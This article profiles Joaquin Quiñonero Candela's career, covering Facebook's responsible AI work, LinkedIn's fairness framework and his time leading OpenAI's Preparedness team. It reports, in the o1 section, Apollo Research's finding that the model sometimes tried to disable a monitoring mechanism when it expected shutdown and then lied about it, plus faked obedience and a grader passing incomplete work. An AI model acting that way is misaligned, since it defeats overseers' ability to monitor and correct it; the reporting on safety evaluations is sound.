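# Joaquin Quiñonero Candela after Facebook: LinkedIn, OpenAI's Preparedness team and his views on responsible AI

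## From Facebook to LinkedIn and OpenAI: the jobs and the Facebook record

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela is a machine-learning researcher and engineering manager who led Facebook's work on responsible AI until September 2021 and later held posts at LinkedIn and OpenAI. Responsible AI work aims to find and reduce harms from AI products, such as unfair treatment of groups, unreliability, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Before leading this work, he built much of the machine-learning system that selects which advertisements and posts Facebook's users see.

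Quiñonero Candela's moves at OpenAI made news because he had led its Preparedness team. OpenAI set up the team in late 2023 to measure and forecast the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm, for example through help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. He took over the team in 2024 and stepped down less than a year later to become an intern on the company's health team. He then ran recruiting, and by early 2026 he was back in a technical post. OpenAI had already lost several senior safety people when he left Preparedness, so critics took his exit as another sign of trouble. A long magazine investigation in 2021 had also made him the central figure in a story about what a responsible AI team can and can't do inside a company that wants to grow.

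### The posts and their dates

Most of the exact dates are Quiñonero Candela's own, taken from Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a page that appears to copy his LinkedIn profile. Other documents support some of them. MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Perspectives* (2021), the announcement of a talk that October, also gives September 2021 as the end of his time at Facebook. The annual report of Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs (2021) lists him among the new non-resident fellows of its Technology and Public Purpose Project.

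| Dates on the profile | Post |
|---|---|
| May 2012 – Feb 2014 | Facebook: engineering manager, advertising |
| Feb 2014 – Apr 2018 | Facebook: director of engineering, Applied Machine Learning |
| Apr 2018 – Nov 2019 | Facebook: director, Society and AI Lab |
| Nov 2019 – Sep 2021 | Facebook: Distinguished Tech Lead for Responsible AI |
| Dec 2021 – Jun 2023 | Belfer Center, Harvard: senior fellow |
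| Feb 2022 – Mar 2024 | LinkedIn: Technical Fellow for AI |
| Mar 2024 – Apr 2025 | OpenAI: head of Preparedness |
| Apr 2025 – Jun 2025 | OpenAI: intern, health team |
| Jun 2025 – Feb 2026 | OpenAI: head of recruiting |
| From Feb 2026 | OpenAI: member of technical staff |

He probably joined OpenAI in March 2024 and took over Preparedness later. That July, Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024) said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had named him and Lilian Weng to run the team in place of Aleksander Madry. In OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), a recorded public conversation, he recalled first joining a tiny group that worked on how people interact with AI.

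Alongside these jobs, he sat on the board of the Partnership on AI, an organisation concerned with the social consequences of AI, and on the Spanish government's AI advisory council. By 2025 he had also joined the technical advisory board of Inditex, the Spanish clothing group that owns Zara.

### Karen Hao's report

Most later accounts of Quiñonero Candela's Facebook years draw on Karen Hao's article *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021), which MIT Technology Review published on March 11. In the spring of 2020, a Facebook communications director had offered Hao a deeper look at the company's AI work, and she chose to focus on Quiñonero Candela. She wanted to know what his team was doing about lies and hate speech on the platform. After many hours of interviews with him and with current and former employees, she concluded that the team had never made those problems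 its main focus.

Her account begins with his advertising team, which trained models on records of clicks to learn which narrow groups of users tended to respond to which ads. Within a year the team had cut the time needed to build, train and test a new model from between six and eight weeks to one week. The people who ran the news feed then used the technique to predict likes and shares. As head of Applied Machine Learning, he later built FBLearner Flow, a platform on which engineers with little AI experience could train and launch a model within days. By mid-2016 more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using it, and they had trained over a million models.

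The engineers tested each new model on a small sample of users and discarded it if it lowered engagement (likes, comments, shares and so on) too much. Hao argued that models which pass this test also favour outrage and falsehood, because both get people to engage. Her evidence included a 2016 presentation, obtained by the Wall Street Journal, in which a Facebook researcher attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to the company's own recommendation tools.

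The responsible AI work started in April 2018, soon after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of tens of millions of users. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, asked Quiñonero Candela to form a team to examine the societal impact of Facebook's algorithms, a directive Hao called a little vague. The new Society and AI Lab had five people. They discussed ideas such as finding comments with extreme opinions and hiding them by default. They also hoped the lab would become a central office that could stop AI projects that broke its guidelines. But former employees told Hao that work that did nothing for growth struggled to get funding, and many of the lab's ideas stayed theoretical.

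That changed after August 2018, when Donald Trump and other Republicans stepped up their accusations that Facebook suppressed conservatives. On September 20, Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since the lab's creation. Zuckerberg wanted to know everything about AI bias and how to remove it from the models that moderate content. AI bias means that an algorithm discriminates between groups of users. For example, an ad system might show certain jobs or homes to white people but not to minorities. According to Hao, work on AI bias became the lab's top priority from that meeting on and received staff and money.

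The main product was Fairness Flow, a tool that lets engineers compare a model's accuracy across groups, such as a speech recogniser's accuracy across accents. No product team had to run it, and pay incentives still depended on engagement and growth. In 2020 the lab merged with a data-privacy team to form Responsible AI, but the larger team had no mandate to work on the recommendation systems either. Hao obtained a list of the company's other projects on misinformation, hate speech and polarization, and concluded that nobody else had such a mandate.

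Hao interviewed Quiñonero Candela for the last time a month after the riot at the US Capitol, with the communications director on the call. When she asked what part Facebook had played in the riot, he began to talk about diversity in the AI teams. She asked again, and he said he had no easy answer. He said his team hadn't looked at changing the ranking models because that was the job of other teams and his own could not feasibly study everything. He argued that AI was often blamed unfairly, since people would spread lies and hate speech with or without it. Hao said the algorithms had surely changed something. "I don't know," he answered, and then added with more conviction, "Honest to God. I don't know."

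The answer is hard to judge. People disagreed about the size of the effect, as the replies to the article showed. But Facebook's own researchers had studied the question for years, and one told Hao of "study after study" in which models that maximize engagement increased polarization. Hao did not report whether Quiñonero Candela had read that work.

### What Facebook and its defenders replied

Facebook rejected the motive Hao gave for the work on bias, which was that it protected growth and headed off regulation. A spokesperson told her that the company had set up the team simply because this was "the right thing to do". The company also had an answer on the remit. Work on how ranking affects misinformation, the spokesperson said, sits with the teams that have the expertise for each part of the platform. If that is right, there was nothing odd about a responsible AI team that left misinformation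 alone, and it makes little sense to fault its leader for not doing other people's work. (Schroepfer had told Hao something rather different in an earlier interview: for an important and poorly defined problem, a dedicated central team was best practice.)

The most combative reply came from Yann LeCun, who had built Facebook's fundamental AI research lab. In tweets collected in The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021), he said the article was full of factual errors and "incorrect assumptions of ill intent". He pointed out that polarization in the United States had begun to rise before Facebook existed, and that it had fallen in many countries with just as much Facebook use. He blamed cable news and talk radio. On Myanmar, where hate speech on the platform had fed violence against the Rohingya minority, he granted that the company had been too slow, but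 said it had then taken down the government's fake accounts, hired Burmese-speaking moderators, and built a Burmese–English translation system and detectors for hateful and violent posts.

The AI newsletter The Batch sided with Hao on the main point, but its item *Social Engagement vs. Social Good* also included information that her article had covered only briefly. According to Facebook, AI had flagged around 95 percent of the hate speech it removed between July and September 2020. Facebook also publicly supported regulation of social media, including rules against disinformation. According to the newsletter, LeCun also objected to Hao's description of how Facebook ranks content and of Quiñonero Candela's role.

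LeCun's comparison between countries is a serious problem for the view that Facebook's algorithms are the main cause of polarization, but much less of a problem for Hao's narrower claim about what one team was and wasn't allowed to work on. The 95 percent figure is similarly limited, because it counts only posts that Facebook removed, not those that stayed up. The two sides disagree most directly about detection. Hao argued that a moderation model needs thousands or even millions of examples before it can catch a new kind of falsehood, so filters will always lag while the ranking system promotes whatever they miss. LeCun replied that Facebook's newer multilingual systems detect hate speech without much training data. If they work as well as he said, a good part of her case against relying on filters is weaker, though hate speech in a new language is easier to detect than a new conspiracy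 theory.

There is little disagreement about his remit. The MIT Media Lab biography from October 2021 lists the areas he led at Facebook as fairness and inclusiveness, robustness, privacy, transparency and accountability, but not misinformation or polarization. By late March 2021, the magazine had corrected two points: whether Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of global policy, had used Fairness Flow, and when an engineering director joined. Neither correction affects the account of his remit.

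### What Hao laid at his door, and what at his superiors'

Hao held Quiñonero Candela responsible for the targeting models and the platform that spread them through the company. She also showed him evading her questions. But she wrote that other people made the decisions that mattered most to her argument. In her telling, Zuckerberg's desire for growth set the priorities, and leadership weakened or halted projects that would have reduced engagement.

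His team's guidance on political fairness contradicted the conduct she criticised. The documentation for Fairness Flow used the example of a model that detects misinformation. If conservatives post a greater share of the misinformation, the team wrote, a fair model should flag a greater share of conservative posts, and the same goes for liberals. Members of Kaplan's policy team, however, took fairness to mean that such a model must not affect conservatives more than liberals. According to a former researcher, they once blocked a detector of medical misinformation because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern and said the press had mischaracterised individual cases. Many of these episodes happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so they can't be cases of Facebook ignoring his team's advice.

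Hao wrote that Quiñonero Candela took the ethics of his work seriously and had stayed at Facebook after Cambridge Analytica because he thought he could do more good inside the company than outside. In a tweet included in the Verge article *Go read this story on how Facebook's focus on growth*, she described her subject as "good people genuinely trying to do the right thing" inside "a rotten system".

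### How the press used the record afterwards

Other outlets were less careful when they retold the story. In its notes to a podcast interview with Hao, *Why Facebook Refuses to Fix the Misinformation Crisis It Created* (2021), Earwolf wrote that Facebook's AI teams had been told to stop fighting misinformation. The Batch credited Quiñonero Candela's own team with models that reduced disinformation until management redirected the work. Hao had described research of that kind but had not attributed it to his team.

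The same slippage appeared in reports of his departure. Business Insider's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela Has Left Facebook's Responsible AI Team* (2021) relied largely on Hao's article but stated that Zuckerberg had chosen him to fight misinformation. Hao wrote that Schroepfer gave him the job and that Zuckerberg later steered it towards bias. The difference matters for his reputation because a reader of Business Insider would conclude that he had failed at a task that, on Hao's evidence, his team never had.

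Facebook told Business Insider that Hao's article had not driven Quiñonero Candela out. He announced in June 2021, three months after the article was published, that he was leaving to support his wife while she rebuilt her career and to have time with their children before they left home. He repeated these reasons elsewhere. *A Top Facebook AI Researcher Departs After Almost a Decade* (Paul, 2021) quoted the announcement at length, along with a warm tribute from Schroepfer, but did not mention Hao's article. The case for a connection rests on the timing, which is weak evidence.

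Over the next two years, Quiñonero Candela's Facebook record served mostly as a qualification. The Belfer Center named him and Karen Hao among five new non-resident fellows in its 2021 report. The MIT Media Lab advertised his talk as "a perspective from the trenches", with lessons from 15 years of AI at massive scale. After he moved to LinkedIn, the podcast notes in EqualAI's *Can we meet business goals AND attain responsible AI?* introduced him as "formerly at Facebook and Microsoft", and his own biography on AI Commons' *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela* described his Facebook roles in much the same words as the Media Lab had.

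When he took over Preparedness, Reuters described him as an OpenAI executive stepping in for Madry. The harshest coverage was Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* in April 2025, which placed his exit among a run of departures from OpenAI's safety teams and did not mention Facebook. The omission is a little surprising, because a critic could have asked whether he had more real authority at OpenAI than at Facebook. His Facebook lab had hoped for the power to stop projects but never got it. At OpenAI, according to his profile, he chaired the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that reviewed models before release.

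By the time Quiñonero Candela ran recruiting at OpenAI, his work at Facebook was mentioned only briefly, as one of his achievements. OpenAI introduced him in July 2025 by saying that he had founded Facebook's Applied Machine Learning team and led its technical strategy for responsible AI. He summed up his decade there as "building out the applied ML team for the entire company", and mentioned AI fairness, the study of whether a system treats groups of people equally, only when his account reached LinkedIn. When OpenAI later advertised for a new head of Preparedness, the background in Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* was the turnover in OpenAI's safety teams: Madry's reassignment, Weng's exit a few months after she took over, and Quiñonero Candela's move to recruiting.

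## What he argues about responsible AI

In the weeks after he left Facebook, Quiñonero Candela gave two public talks on responsible AI. The first was with Pascale Fung, who directed an AI research centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. According to the event page, CAiRE's *Responsible AI Is Primarily A Human Question* (2021), its theme was that people who want to build AI responsibly should first focus on leading a meaningful life. Three weeks later, on October 28, 2021, Andrew Lippman of the MIT Media Lab interviewed him under the title "Responsible AI: A perspective from the trenches". The announcement, MIT Media Lab's *Responsible AI with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela* (2021), describes the subject as the risks and "difficult ethical tradeoffs" that emerge as AI becomes more powerful and more common.

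After joining LinkedIn, he took up the more practical question of whether a company can meet its business goals and also attain responsible AI, on EqualAI's podcast. The episode's title includes the answer "we can and must". The published notes list topics but don't set out his reasoning. One topic is the need for diversity if AI is to be effective, which suggests he argued partly that some responsible practices also make the technology work better. The notes also list a live discussion at the Belfer Center on choice, control and content policies between him and Karen Hao, the reporter who had criticised his team's narrow remit.

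### When business and responsibility conflict

"We can" is hard to defend when the responsible choice costs money. If Hao was right, Facebook's news feed was such a case, because the changes that would have reduced polarization would also have reduced engagement.

Quiñonero Candela came closest to answering this in the Belfer Center's *Technology Primer*, a guide to social media recommendation algorithms that he wrote with Constanza Vidal Bustamante and three others in August 2022. They attributed to critics the charge, also found in Hao's article, that ranking by engagement favours harmful posts. But they themselves wrote of "mounting evidence" of harms, including the spread of misinformation and worse mental health. They said a platform could design its algorithm for well-being or factual accuracy instead, but warned that this usually involves trade-offs and unforeseen consequences.

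They wanted government regulation and external oversight of those trade-offs as well as self-governance by the companies, and more access to the platforms' data for outside researchers and regulators. They also reported legal scholars' argument that privacy and antitrust laws are more feasible than making platforms liable for the posts they host or promote. Such laws would give users more control over their data and a wider choice of algorithms, without the government favouring any kind of content.

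So in 2022, at least, he did not think that profit and responsibility always go together. The podcast's slogan fits the primer if it means a company can achieve both when outsiders have some power over it. But the primer's executive summary does not address what a company should do when a less harmful ranking would reduce its platform's engagement and no law requires the change.

### Two kinds of fairness at LinkedIn

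His most detailed argument concerns the narrower problem of what fairness requires of engineers at LinkedIn, which uses AI to recommend jobs, rank candidates for recruiters and suggest new contacts. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) divides this problem in two.

They began with a recruiter who searches for candidates and gets a list of 80 men and 20 women. If women make up 20% of the people qualified for the job, a model that assesses every candidate accurately will produce such a list. That is fair under a principle of equality, but it may not be under a principle of equity, because women may have faced barriers to getting the qualifications, or the requirements may exclude women who could do the job equally well. An equity principle might therefore call for more than 20 women. But to include them, the model would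 have to treat candidates differently because of their gender, which equality forbids.

The solution was to stop asking the model to do both:

**AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity**

Engineers are responsible for equal treatment by the model. Product equity covers what else LinkedIn might do for groups that face barriers, through its goals, policies and design. The recruiter in the example might see a "diversity nudge", a message that points out the shortage of women and suggests related skills or broader search terms. LinkedIn also let recruiters hide candidates' names and photos.

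Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argued that engineers can't know enough about the setting in which a product operates, and so shouldn't have to decide how much equality to trade for equity. Those decisions, they wrote, need research with users and close oversight. Someone also has to revisit them as the law and social conditions change, because an adjustment hidden inside a model could stay in effect long after the reason for it had gone.

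This is a good argument for taking the decision away from engineers, but the authors did not name a committee or executive to make it instead. They wrote that product teams must commit to supporting the work, that some equity goals depend on customers who choose to pursue them, and that they hoped to describe the equity strategy in future work. Product teams at Facebook had been free to ignore his team's fairness tool, and teams could ignore this framework too, because it gives nobody in particular the final decision.

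### What the measure detects

LinkedIn uses predictive parity to measure equal treatment when a model allocates something scarce, such as a place in a recruiter's search results. Among people with the same score, the outcome that the model predicts should occur equally often in every group. This is written Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, where Y is the outcome, A the person's group and Ŷ the score, and it means that once the score is known, the group adds no information about the outcome. To test a model, engineers plot the actual rate of the outcome against the score, with one curve for each group, and check that the curves overlap.

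Quiñonero Candela's team at Facebook had used similar reasoning in its advice on detecting misinformation. He also co-wrote Facebook's published approach to fairness, which builds on a form of predictive parity but focuses on the cut-off for yes-or-no decisions.

In this example with invented numbers, a model recommends profiles and predicts how likely each recommendation is to lead to a new connection. Groups A and B have 100 members each, and the model gives only two scores.

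| Model's score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60 people, 24 connections (40%) | 20 people, 12 connections (60%) |
| 0.10 | 40 people, 4 connections (10%) | 80 people, 8 connections (10%) |

The groups match at a score of 0.10. At 0.40 they differ by 20 percentage points, which a check for predictive parity detects. The model has underrated 20 members of group B. The correction raises their score to 0.60, the rate at which their recommendations succeed, and moves them above everyone else in the ranking.

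Suppose the page has room for 80 recommendations. The same 60 people from A and 20 from B fill it as before the correction, but in a different order. The model satisfies predictive parity, yet 60% of group A get a place and only 20% of group B. Demographic parity, which compares those two shares, would still show a large gap. So would equalized odds, which compares people with the same actual outcome. Of the people whose recommendations would lead to a connection, 24 of 28 in A get a place (86%), compared with 12 of 20 in B (60%).

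That last comparison fits poorly with LinkedIn's description of its rule. The authors wrote that similarly qualified members should receive similar opportunities whatever their group. In the example, people who would succeed get a place at quite different rates in the two groups. The model still passes because predictive parity requires only that a given score correspond to the same chance of success in both groups.

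The authors knew that these measures conflict, and noted that their choice agreed with the responsible AI standard of Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner. They conceded that the choice might merely preserve the status quo, or even harm underrepresented groups, and called this a "conscious choice". They argued that a model which meets the standard does not add to society's existing bias, and that the company can then work on the remaining inequality through the product.

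One of their proposals concerns groups whose members have rarely used LinkedIn. The model has few outcomes to learn from for these people, so it gives them low scores and doesn't show them, which means it never collects the missing data. They suggested using perhaps 5% of sessions to show people who might be qualified but whose prospects the model can't yet predict, and adding the successes to the training data. In their hypothetical example, a list moves from 75% men and 25% women to 54% and 46% as the total number of connections grows. They admitted that if the list settles at 70% and 30%, it is unclear whether that is the true long-term rate or whether the model has failed to learn.

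Exploration helps less when the outcomes themselves are unfair. If recruiters contact fewer women than equally able men, the data will contain that prejudice, and a model that accurately predicts it will pass the test. More data from the same recruiters won't change this. Hiding names and photos might, but that is a product decision, so it falls in the half of the framework with no named decision-maker.

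### The trial on People Also Viewed

The authors tried the method on "People Also Viewed", a list of other profiles that LinkedIn shows to someone viewing a profile. The list was the second-largest source of profile views on the site. Recommendations of women led to more connections than recommendations of men with the same score, so the model was underrating women.

The framework requires a team to look for the cause, and then try remedies that use no demographic data, before it corrects by gender. Even then, the team must use as little demographic data as possible. In this case, women were not badly underrepresented in the training data, where they made up about 45% of the recommended members. An audit found no inputs that the model should not have used.

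The gap started at 13.3%. Adding a broad set of ordinary member features lowered it only to 13.1%, and the best method of selecting features without gender reduced it to 10.7%. When the team gave the model gender as an input, the gap fell to 2.8%. Adjusting the scores separately for men and women, as in the invented example, closed it completely on past data. The model also became slightly better at ranking.

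LinkedIn then compared the old and new versions on live users. The gap shrank again, and total profile actions, such as clicks on a recommended profile, rose by 2%. The team had worried that more visibility would bring women more harassment, but women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and their reports of unwanted requests fell slightly. Their reply rate to messages fell from 31.3% to 30.6%, which the team thought tolerable. The team called these three comparisons only a reasonable heuristic, because the same woman could appear under both versions of the model and blur the difference.

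This trial is the best evidence for "we can". LinkedIn found unequal treatment in a major product, corrected it, and gained on the metric it cared about most. The gain is less surprising than it looks, because closing a gap in predictive parity makes predictions more accurate, which helps a recommendation business. Predictive parity is probably the common fairness measure least likely to hurt the business, whereas demographic parity might well have reduced clicks. Predictive parity also assumes that the predicted outcome is worth pursuing, so a model that predicted clicks on false news stories equally well for every group would satisfy it.

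The paper calls for removing any input that a model uses without good justification, even if performance drops. It gives no equivalent rule for equity measures that would cost LinkedIn money.

The test also depends on knowing who belongs to which group, which is much harder for race than for gender. According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), LinkedIn has race or ethnicity data for about 6% of its US members, all of whom volunteered it. That is too few for general fairness testing, and the volunteers may not resemble everyone else. Statistical corrections for this identified the direction of the bias but did not reliably estimate its size.

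### Trust in the people who build AI

By July 2025 Quiñonero Candela was OpenAI's head of recruiting. In an OpenAI Forum conversation before an audience of about 11,000, he returned to the theme of his Hong Kong talk. He said there was "no blueprint" for building the technology or deploying it responsibly. He argued that a company in that position needs adaptable people who act on their own initiative, and that culture, which he defined as what people do "when you're not looking", holds them together. He said the focus should be on the humans in order to build beneficial AI.

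He illustrated this with a story about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who had spoken at a responsible AI workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2018 or 2019. Someone asked Ma what it would take for him to trust AI as it became more powerful. Ma replied that he would need to know who had built it and what their intentions and values were. Quiñonero Candela said the answer had stuck with him.

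Nobody can write rules in advance for every decision about a new technology, and reviewers never see most of the small choices that engineers make. If those engineers don't care about the consequences, formal checks will miss a lot.

Ma, however, wanted to *know* who the builders were and what they valued, which takes more than good hiring. People outside a company have few ways to find that out. They can judge published test results or an independent audit far more easily than the character of several thousand employees. The Facebook story is also a reason not to rely on character, since Hao thought well of the people on Quiñonero Candela's team and blamed the system around them. The OpenAI culture he praised, where in his words "there's no sitting around asking for permission," is also in some tension with responsibility.

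He had the same faith in people when it came to hiring, and said that AI would not replace recruiters and that humans would make the decisions. He said AI tools could find good candidates who lacked a polished profile and help interviewers write up their notes, which he hoped would make the process fairer. He gave no evidence that such tools treat groups equally, although his own LinkedIn paper sets out a way to check. He was more sceptical of ChatGPT's summaries of interviews it had conducted for him with his recruiting team. He found that they glossed over important details, so he spent 10 to 12 hours reading all of the transcripts himself, almost 75,000 words.

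In the Forum conversation, he praised Preparedness for replacing impressions with quantitative tests but did not mention outside checks. It was a recruiting event, so the omission doesn't show that he rejected them. At LinkedIn, he and his co-authors had promised to seek advice from customers, academics and advocacy groups, but they committed only to "explore approaches" to audits by outside experts. His clearest support for external oversight is in the 2022 primer, which was about social media companies.

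## Leading OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2024 to 2025

Quiñonero Candela took over a team first led by Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor. When OpenAI announced the team, an employee posting as leopold on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the team would test models and also draw up and maintain the company's policy on catastrophic risks. One reader asked whether senior management would listen if the team concluded that OpenAI should stop its research, but nobody from the company answered in the thread.

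Quiñonero Candela's profile lists him as head from March 2024, but the July date in the press has better support. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that OpenAI had removed Madry from the post only the week before, and Obsolete also gives July. July also fits Quiñonero Candela's recollection that he was asked to help with Preparedness after he had started in the safety systems team. The profile has no entry for that earlier work, so he probably merged the two jobs into one entry.

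The arrangement looked provisional, since Reuters reported that he and Weng were taking over "in the meanwhile". According to Obsolete's summary of reporting by The Information, Tejal Patwardhan, one of the team's first members, managed its daily work.

### The rules he inherited

"We really need to have science," Madry said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), when the company published the first version of its rules. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. It sorted such risks into four categories and rated each as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Low meant that a model added little to what people could already do. The other levels, somewhat shortened, were these:

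| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster | Develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help | Does this across all software, or invents and carries out whole attacks from a broad goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Helps experts create a known threat | Lets an expert develop a new threat, or someone with basic training create one | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone create a known one, or does all the production work itself |
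| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Model autonomy | Chains actions together and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small scale | Does open-ended research engineering that brings self-improvement closer | Survives and copies itself unaided, escapes, or does AI research fully on its own |

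An assessment began with a version of the model that had no safeguards. The Preparedness team was supposed to look for the "worst known case", so OpenAI promised to test versions that had been fine-tuned, or given extra training, to make them better at a particular misuse. The team then ran the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. Both sets of ratings went into a table called the Scorecard.

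A model's rating before safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft. The company could release a model only if it scored Medium or below in every category after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below. So a model that was High in biology before safeguards and Medium after them could be released, but one that went from Critical to High had to stay inside the company.

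The team sent its findings to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which assessed the evidence and recommended what to do. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designated, made the decision, and the board could reverse it. Leadership could also decide without consulting the SAG.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was pleasantly surprised by the framework. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he welcomed its existence and many of its features, but thought that the Critical thresholds were too high and that the rules would work only if OpenAI honoured their spirit. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative.

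### From test results to release: the case of o1

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, is an example of how this worked under Quiñonero Candela. It was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI (2024) published the results on December 5 in o1's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

In cybersecurity, the testers gave o1 more than a hundred "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each, o1 solved 46% of the high-school-level challenges and 13% of the professional-level ones. The SAG rated o1's cybersecurity risk Low.

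The biology results were more worrying. Experts with doctorates compared o1's answers to questions about creating a biological threat with answers from some of the best human experts in an earlier test. Without safeguards, o1 won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy and 80% on how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory. But it did worse than the median expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it failed most tests of routine tasks such as ordering DNA online. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but couldn't give a novice the necessary laboratory skills, which almost exactly matches version 1's definition of Medium.

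Nine specialists held 42 conversations with the unprotected model about nuclear and radiological weapons. They rated four of the conversations High, but other experts reviewed those ratings and lowered all four. OpenAI used no classified information and admitted that this limited what it could test.

To measure persuasion, OpenAI used posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human judges found o1's arguments more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90% of the time, and the SAG rated its persuasion risk Medium. The SAG rated its autonomy risk Low. The model fixed about 41% of a set of 500 real software problems but failed the main tests of acquiring resources, such as renting a processor from a cloud company. An automatic grader sometimes passed the o1 models on such tasks, until people read the logs and found that major parts were missing.

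| Category | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| CBRN | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |
| **Overall** | **Medium** | **Medium** |

To be cautious, the SAG gave o1 the same ratings after safeguards as before. Medium was the highest level that allowed release, so o1 qualified without any credit for its safeguards, and OpenAI released it.

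The Low rating for autonomy is questionable. Version 1 set Medium at either acquiring resources or doing well-specified coding tasks on a small, specially prepared project with basic supporting software. A model that fixes two in five real software problems can arguably do the second. OpenAI's explanation of the rating mentioned escape, self-improvement and resource acquisition, but not coding tasks. A Medium rating wouldn't have stopped the release, though. The persuasion rating has a different weakness, because beating Reddit users in an argument is little evidence of how close a model is to swaying a whole country.

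Outside organisations also tested o1, and their findings weren't part of the Scorecard. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, instructed o1 to pursue a goal and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. When o1 had reason to think it would be shut down, it tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in 5% of runs, and it nearly always lied about this when asked. Apollo thought o1 wasn't capable enough as an independent agent for this behaviour to lead to catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do on their own, found that an earlier version of o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task. It warned that better tools might raise the result.

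OpenAI called its tests a lower bound on the risk and ran them on a "near-final" model rather than the exact one it released. It has long since surpassed that model and abandoned the scale used to score it.

It is hard to tell how much of this was Quiñonero Candela's own work. The card's credits list him as one of six people under "Safety Leadership", alongside Madry and Weng, and list Patwardhan among the leads for o1's safety work. Quiñonero Candela says on his profile that his team "produced and oversaw" every system card. But the o1 credits list separate groups for safety research and red teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave), so "oversaw" is probably more accurate for much of the work.

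### What he said as head of Preparedness

OpenAI had released an early version, o1-preview, in September 2024, and Apollo had already found it faking obedience in tests. Quiñonero Candela discussed the risks in The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving*. He said that current models couldn't open bank accounts or acquire processors by themselves, and that "we know from model autonomy evaluations that we're not there yet." He still argued for studying such dangers early. It would be fine if the worries proved unfounded, he said, but the company would regret failing to anticipate the dangers if that held up later progress.

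The December tests of o1 supported what he said about the processors. He had less support when he said that OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning for signs of misalignment and planned to expand this by having models flag suspicious cases for human experts to review. Three months later, OpenAI described a "rudimentary" monitor that it had tried on about 100,000 artificial prompts, not on real conversations. The monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive. This was useful research, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI was monitoring o1's reasoning in everyday use.

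In the OpenAI Forum, he later praised quantitative tests over "vibe-based" discussions, and the o1 card partly supports his view. It reports that o1 solved 13% of the professional hacking challenges, so anyone can see the result and debate its implications. But the ratings also required judgment. The SAG had to decide whether help to an expert was "meaningful", and the experts on nuclear weapons disagreed about the same conversations. The team was also always swamped, according to the Forum's host, because its work was "on the critical path" to releasing products.

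### What version 2 changed

OpenAI published version 2 of the framework on April 15, 2025, after he had left the team. He says he drove its creation, and a company spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been "really closely involved" in preparing it. It is unclear from these statements which changes were his.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the harm it might cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, along with several dangerous model behaviours, such as self-copying, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test).

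OpenAI removed persuasion from both lists, a change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said in effect that it would deal with persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. This awkwardly resembles Facebook's approach, which had also left such problems to teams other than Quiñonero Candela's. At OpenAI, though, his team had at least measured persuasion and published the results before the company took it out of the framework.

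OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, leaving only High and Critical, explaining that the lower two "were not operationally involved" in the work. This is hard to reconcile with the o1 card, in which the company said it had strengthened its safeguards because two categories had recently risen to Medium.

Version 2 also moved some dangers down a level. A model that let anyone create a known biological weapon was Critical under version 1 but is High under version 2, so the strictest rules, which can halt development, no longer apply to it. For self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be progress running five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

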